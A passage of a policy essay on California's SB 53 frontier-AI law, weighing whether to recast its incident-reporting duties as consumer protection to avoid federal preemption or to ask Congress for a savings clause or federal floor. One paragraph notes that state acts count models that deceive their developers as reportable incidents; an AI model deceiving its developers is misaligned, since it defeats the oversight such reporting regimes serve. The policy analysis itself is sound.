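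Some of these remedies exist already. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT under the state's deceptive practices law and ordinary rules on negligence, fraud and public nuisance, asking for damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land. After the Hugging Face attack, Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition of 15 states demanding information from OpenAI. His office's announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, appeared under the heading of fraud protection and consumer alerts. A new consumer law would therefore add less than it seems to. It would mainly provide early notice, because lawsuits usually start after someone has been hurt or a company has made the news.

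Private lawsuits are also a poor substitute for SB 53 when the risk is catastrophic. A company that caused thousands of deaths could not pay damages for all of them, so the threat of being sued would not reflect the full danger. Customers are unlikely to sue over a risk that has not yet harmed them.

### Whether a different aim misleads voters

One objection to reframing is that voters need to know why their legislators passed a law to judge whether it has worked. This objection applies whether or not the law would survive in court. Suppose California reenacted SB 53's duty to report incidents as a consumer measure and kept the reports confidential. A voter who looked it up would read about reliable products and might ask whether complaints had fallen, while the officials running the program would be looking for signs of a catastrophe.

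The original record is much more open about the bill's purpose, so even people who disagreed with its aims knew what they were. When Senator Scott Wiener expanded the bill in July 2025, he presented it in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* as a transparency requirement for the largest AI companies. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that incident reporting would help the state track and address severe or high-risk events in time.

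A misleading aim can also change how a law works. SB 53 requires courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes. If its stated purpose became helping customers, a judge would have good reason to find that an unclear duty didn't cover Larkfield's internal model, even if the legislators who wrote that purpose privately wanted such models covered.

Consumers, workers and public buyers have real interests in how AI companies behave. Legislators often support the same bill for different reasons, and the preamble doesn't have to list them all. A union that wants to protect employees and a scientist who fears bioweapons can both support a stronger whistleblower law without deceiving anyone.

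That reply is convincing when the duties really serve the stated aim. One test is whether legislators would still want a duty if federal regulators handled catastrophic risk perfectly. They would still have reason to protect employees from retaliation and to require notice of breaches that endanger customers, but very little reason to collect confidential summaries about models that nobody outside the company uses. Presenting those summaries as consumer protection would mislead voters even if every consumer finding in the preamble were true.

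Legislators can also be open about the federal constraint. The sponsors of New York's Indian Point law said which purposes they thought federal law allowed, and Judge Karas counted their openness in the state's favor. California legislators could say that they would prefer to regulate catastrophic risk, that Congress had stopped them, and that they were passing a narrower law because customers needed it. A court that searched for hidden motives might still quote their stated preference against them. But if they had really redesigned the law for that purpose, its duties would support their explanation.

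California has become more explicit about safety. In September Newsom ordered agencies to develop new safety rules after a series of incidents, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, released on November 18, would have the state set baseline safety standards, widen incident reporting, order emergency shutdowns and limit AI systems that design their own successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

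Each of these announcements would make it harder for California to claim later that the same duties were mainly meant to protect consumers. That is no reason for the state to be less candid now. Federal law does not occupy the field, and disguising its safety rules would confuse California's own voters to avoid preemption by a federal law that may never pass.

### Asking Congress for permission

A state that wants to regulate catastrophic risk can also ask Congress for permission. Congress could write a savings clause for particular state duties, such as incident reports to emergency officials, or set a federal floor that states may add to. Either would let California keep the duty that fits its real aim and explain it honestly. The duty would still cover the original Larkfield, because neither approach depends on customers or contracts.

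A savings clause has the advantage of being modest, since Congress could take over frameworks and audits and let states keep only their incident reports. Companies would have trouble calling those reports a heavy burden, because the three state acts define a critical safety incident the same way and require little detail. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has publicly called for SB 53 to be strengthened, according to Mission Local, so the company would find it awkward to oppose such a clause.

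But a narrow savings clause could quickly become outdated. Requirements to shut down dangerous models had lost support by June 2026, when CSIS found none in the newer state bills it compared. Five months later, California's recommendations brought them back. If Congress had preserved only the state duties that existed in June, California could not have acted on what it learned over the summer. A federal floor would let states respond to new evidence without returning to Congress.

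Federal rules could also improve on SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum noted in its comparison with the state acts that the June draft, the Great American AI Act, did not require actual harm before a company had to report a critical safety incident. Larkfield would therefore probably have had to report its stolen weights to a federal center within 15 days. But the draft's definition of an incident left out models that deceive their developers, which the state acts include. Because the draft would have displaced those acts, the country would have lost reports of deception while gaining reports of thefts that caused no harm. If Congress used the draft's definition as a minimum and left the state laws in force, governments would receive both kinds of report.

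The case against a floor is that companies could face different rules in many states, and California has accepted a version of this argument. SB 53 overrides any local law adopted since January 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so Los Angeles and San Francisco cannot add their own. California could answer that it replaced local rules with a working state law, while Congress might replace state duties with weaker ones. That is a fair distinction, but it makes California's case for a floor weaker if the federal law is strong.

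Some of California's own representatives would prefer federal regulation. Congressman Ro Khanna, who opposed Wiener's earlier bill, told Mission Local that it was the better way. Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to lead on national security, because states often lack the expertise and resources. If a federal agency received detailed incident reports and had to share them with state emergency officials, California might not need its own reporting duty.

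Congress can refuse California's request, whereas the state can redesign its own laws without anyone's permission. California can do both. It could pass the wider whistleblower law and the customer notice now as separate acts, which are worth having whatever Congress does, and leave the text of SB 53 alone. It could then focus its request to Congress on the duties it cannot honestly justify under any other aim, above all the internal-use summaries and the confidential incident reports.
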